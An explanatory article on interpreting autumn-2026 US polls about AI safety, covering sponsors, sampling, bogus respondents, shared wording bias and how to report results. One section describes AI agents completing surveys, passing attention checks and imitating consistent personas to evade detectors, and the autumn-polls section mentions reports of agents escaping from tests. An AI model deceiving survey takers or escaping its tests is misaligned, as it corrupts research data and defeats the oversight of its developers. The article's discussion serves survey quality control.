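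The sponsor's interest is easier to see in the finding at the top of Gold's article, that voters of both parties wanted the American public, not billionaires in Silicon Valley, to decide the future of AI. If the question used similar words, respondents would have found it hard to side with the billionaires. The same voters ranked AI last among 13 issues they cared about, so a headline saying that, of the 13 issues, voters cared least about AI would have been just as accurate.

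It also helps to check which company carried out a poll, because it may work regularly for one side. Bryson Gillette, a public affairs and communications firm, polled on superintelligence in September 2026. It also conducted *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey published by the Future of Life Institute. Two polls by the same firm are weaker confirmation of each other than two polls by unconnected organisations, though the shared firm is not evidence of bad questions.

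Unreported questions are harder to spot. The Pew Research Center marks them in its toplines with the words "additional question held", so readers know they exist. Gaps in the question numbers can be another clue. The *Trump and AI* toplines name no sponsor and contain only four questions, numbered one to four. However, the pollster weighted the answers partly by an attention check, which isn't among the four, so the survey must have included at least one more item. The check may have been the only unreported item, but a campaign that tested ten messages and published the best four could produce a document that looks the same.

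### Who answered

AP-NORC's 2,140 respondents came from AmeriSpeak, NORC's probability panel, which people can't sign up for themselves. Opinion research on AI has seldom used probability samples. In the AI SHARE database, only 18% of the studies with usable information on sampling did.

The published margin of error can make the weaker sample look better. AP-NORC's margin of 2.9 points evidently accounts for weighting and sample design, since a simple random sample of 2,140 people would have a margin of only 2.1. Bryson Gillette's margin of 2.2 points for its 2025 survey of 2,000 people does not account for either. Bryson Gillette also stated that all respondents were randomly selected, but it recruited them by text message and from an online panel, and random selection from a panel of volunteers does not produce a random sample of the public.

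Some respondents in online polls aren't giving opinions at all. In a 2020 study, the Pew Research Center classified between 4% and 7% of respondents from opt-in sources as bogus, because they gave nonsensical answers to open questions, contradicted themselves or showed other signs of answering without reading. In panels recruited from random samples of addresses, the figure was 1%. Attention checks did not solve the problem, since 84% of the bogus respondents passed one.

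Pew found that these people tended to choose positive answers, such as approving of a politician or a policy, rather than answering at random, which would mostly add noise. Suppose 5% of a sample support whatever the pollster proposes. True support of 60% would then appear as 0.95 × 60 + 5, or 62%, which is a small error, but true support of 3% for some extreme proposal would appear as almost 8%. Surprising findings about small minorities therefore need more checking than findings about large majorities.

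False answers can also distort results for small groups within a sample. In another Pew test, 12% of adults under 30 in an opt-in survey claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. If an opt-in poll reports an unusual view of AI among young adults, the result may come from respondents who clicked "yes" to finish sooner.

### Surveys answered by AI programs

Since 2025, pollsters have also had to worry about respondents who let AI answer for them. Some paste single questions into a chatbot, while others can use an agent that completes the whole survey in a web browser. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an agent that passed nearly every attention check in testing.

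AI agents can complete surveys, but it's much less clear how often people use them to answer real polls. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026) cites a warning that language models are a "potential existential threat" to online survey research, attempts to estimate how common AI respondents are on different platforms, and a reply that questions whether there is evidence of substantial contamination.

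*Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) compared AI-assisted and human answers to three real surveys. Existing detection software readily recognised text that a model had written without special instructions, but it did little better than guessing when an agent imitated a person with a consistent background and set of views. The agents still behaved differently from people in ways that could reveal them, although targeted instructions could hide any single clue.

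*The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026) examines whether AI agents pass attention checks by reasoning about the question or by picking up clues in the structure of the web page. A survey company could remove the clues, but it would struggle to write a question that people can answer and a capable model can't.

In the experiments in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), browser agents often identified themselves as AI and refused to complete surveys meant for people. The study recommends asking directly about AI use, tracking keystrokes and adding open-ended attention checks. *The Influence of Fraudulent AI-Generated Responses on Software Engineering Surveys* (2026) examined suspicious answers in four surveys and found that automated detectors were limited and that researchers still needed to inspect answers themselves.

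An AI program answering a poll on AI policy would look like an excellent respondent. It wouldn't tire or misread "audit", so it could make the public appear better informed than it is. Probability panels and telephone interviews offer some protection because outsiders can't enrol large numbers of programs, but a panel member could still use one to answer an online questionnaire.

The damage fake answers could do depends partly on how close the result is. If 510 people in a sample of 1,000 support a measure and 490 oppose it, adding answers from 20 programs that all oppose it would produce a tie. If the people split 600 to 400, a tie would take 200 programs.

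### The polls of autumn 2026

The autumn polls on AI safety followed calls from company leaders for a slowdown and reports of agents escaping from tests. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported on 18 September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Quinnipiac and AP-NORC began interviewing six days later. At the end of the month, Bryson Gillette asked about superintelligent AI, according to Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026).

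| Poll | Conducted or sponsored by | Sample | Question and answer options | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | University | 1,202 adults, margin 3.5 points | Require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development": support or oppose | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| Quinnipiac, same poll | University | Same | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival: four levels | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 14% not so, 11% not at all |
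| Quinnipiac, same poll | University | Same | What AI companies should do about pace: four options | 47% slow down, 30% stop until safety can be evaluated |
| CBS News, published 18 September | Broadcaster | Americans nationwide | Whether to slow or stop AI development | Slow it, but don't stop it |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | News agency and research organisation | 2,140 adults from a probability panel, margin 2.9 points | Speed of AI development in the US: too fast, about right or too slow | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
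| Bryson Gillette, end of September | Communications firm | 1,000 registered voters | Companies building superintelligent AI, defined as smarter than humans at nearly everything | 58% oppose |

The answers to the three questions about pace are more consistent than their headlines suggest. AP-NORC asked people to judge the present speed, so its 64% includes people who want AI to advance slightly more slowly and people who want it to stop. Quinnipiac separated those two groups, and neither had a majority, but most people who chose stopping would presumably accept slower development as a second choice. That would make slowing down the most widely acceptable option, as the CBS headline implies.

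Support for stopping AI development is much less certain. Just under two thirds of respondents in Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey supported an immediate pause, about twice the 30% who chose to stop development in Quinnipiac's poll a year later. The gap is more likely due to Quinnipiac offering slowing down as an alternative than to opinion becoming more relaxed, given the year's news and the growing pessimism in Gallup's polls. The ban on more powerful AI that the AI Policy Institute asked about had similarly lost most of its support when voters could choose guardrails.

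Even small differences in wording can make polls about the pace of AI development impossible to compare. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found in March that 51% of Americans thought AI was developing faster than they expected. It would be wrong to report a rise from that figure to AP-NORC's 64% in September, because someone can be surprised by the speed of AI and still be delighted with it.

### Which findings recur

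Polls by several unconnected organisations find that many people think AI is moving too fast. The share was 64% in AP-NORC's poll and 50% in the poll for Bores's organisation, and Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports 71% in a May poll by YouGov for *The Economist*. These figures span 21 points, so summarising them as "about two thirds" would be too precise. AP-NORC's ratio is more informative, with eight people thinking AI was moving too fast for every one who thought it was moving too slowly.

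Most people also put safety before speed or innovation in every version of the question:

- In Quinnipiac's September poll, 81% said that safety should come before innovation.
- In the *Trump and AI* poll, 76% of likely voters prioritised safety, 12% innovation and 11% were not sure.
- The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports an Axios Harris poll in which 77% wanted companies to get AI right even if progress was slower, and 23% preferred rapid advances.
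- Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) found that 59% wanted AI strictly regulated because of its risks, while 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation.

Rutgers got the lowest figure, and was the only one of the four to ask people to choose strict regulation. The others asked about a priority or about what companies should do. Rutgers's lower figure fits the usual drop in support when a question moves from a goal towards a rule. But supporters still outnumbered opponents by more than two to one, even though the question included a reason to oppose strict regulation.

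Majorities in both parties also prefer safety, with 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans choosing it in the *Trump and AI* poll. The parties differ more on other questions. AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. In a September poll described in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious. Agreement between the parties on what matters most can therefore hide disagreement about how serious the problem is.

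General pessimism about AI is almost as consistent. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys with different wordings and found more negative than positive views in all of them. Only 9% chose the positive answer in the Pew and Gallup surveys, which offered a middle option. The title is a little too strong, because slightly more Americans agreed than disagreed with Ipsos's favourable statement about AI products in 2025, although acquiescence probably increased agreement.

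Other findings depend on very few questions. Bryson Gillette found 58% opposed to superintelligence, which is consistent with the 69% who agreed with a conditional prohibition in the Future of Life Institute's February poll. But the two questions describe superintelligence or the proposed response to it differently, and neither mentions its possible benefits. Both polls come from organisations that campaign on the subject or have worked with such a campaign. The claim that most Americans oppose building superintelligence is plausible, but it would be much stronger if a pollster with no such connection had tested it by also giving respondents an argument for building it.

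The exact figure of 86% for independent safety standards also comes from a single question wording. Polls on related measures support the direction of the result, but they can't confirm that the figure is 86% rather than 70%.

### The same comparison in other countries

In spring 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they were more concerned or more excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Across those countries, a median of 34% were more concerned, 16% were more excited, and 42% were equally concerned and excited. Concern therefore tended to outweigh excitement outside the United States too, but by a smaller margin than among Americans, of whom Pew found that June that 50% were more concerned and 10% more excited.

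This kind of comparison avoids most of the problems that arise when different pollsters write different questions, although a translated word such as "concerned" may be stronger in one language than another. It also can't show what people elsewhere want governments to do. Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country experiment is better for that. It found a preference for safety over innovation in Britain and the United States, but not in China. The American majority for safety is therefore not peculiar to American pollsters or wording.

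### Why averaging doesn't remove a shared bias

Election forecasters often average polls, so it may seem sensible to average the results on AI safety as well. Each result can be thought of as a sum:

> result = true support + shared bias + the poll's own error

Suppose true support for a measure is 60%, every pollster's wording raises measured support by 8 points, and each poll also has a random error of about 4 points. Averaging 16 polls shrinks the random error to about 4/√16, or 1 point, but the shared bias stays at 8, so the average will be close to 68%. Readers who trust the average more than a single poll will be more confident in a figure that is still about 8 points too high.

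Polls on AI can easily share a bias. Many describe the danger a rule would prevent but leave out its drawbacks, and pollsters often copy one another's questions so that they can compare results. Election polls can be checked against the vote, but nothing comparable will show what share of Americans supported independent safety standards in September 2026. Averaging polls also makes sense only if they measured the same thing. An average of the shares answering "too fast", "slow down" and "faster than expected" wouldn't describe any one opinion.

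It helps to look at which side leads, because a bias has to be much larger to reverse a majority than to change its size. In the Rutgers survey, strict regulation led by 34 points, so the wording could have created that lead only by moving more than 17% of respondents from one side to the other. Acquiescence, at about 10 points, would be enough to make any particular percentage unreliable but not to create the lead.

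A consistent direction is still weak evidence if the wording of all the questions favors the same side. Differences in how polls described California's SB 1047 were more than enough to turn a majority for the bill into a plurality against it, yet a reader who saw only the supporters' polls would have found them consistent. The best test is whether the direction holds when someone who hoped for the opposite result writes the question. None of the autumn polls came from an opponent of AI regulation. The direction is more trustworthy for caution in general than for superintelligence, because earlier polls tested support for caution against counter-arguments and costs.

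Repeating the same question can also show a change in opinion when the wording is biased, because a constant bias cancels when a reader subtracts one result from the other. In Quinnipiac's polls, opposition to a new data centre in people's own community rose from 65% in March to 72% in September. If both polls had a margin of error of 3.5 points, the margin for the change is about 5 points, so the 7-point rise is probably real even if the question exaggerated opposition by the same amount each time. Annenberg's figures for opposition were lower but also rose over a similar period.

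### Reporting the result

An accurate sentence about a poll gives the question along with the percentage and adds nothing that respondents weren't asked. It should also give the share opposed, since 60% support means something different when 10% are opposed than when 40% are. Here are two ways to report Quinnipiac's main result. The first misreports independent standards as federal regulation and a slower pace as any cost at all.

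> **Misleading:** Nearly nine in ten Americans demand tough federal regulation of AI, whatever the cost.

An accurate description of one poll result would be "In a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,202 American adults in late September 2026, 86% supported and 9% opposed requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed AI development. The question did not specify who would set the standards or how long the delay might be."
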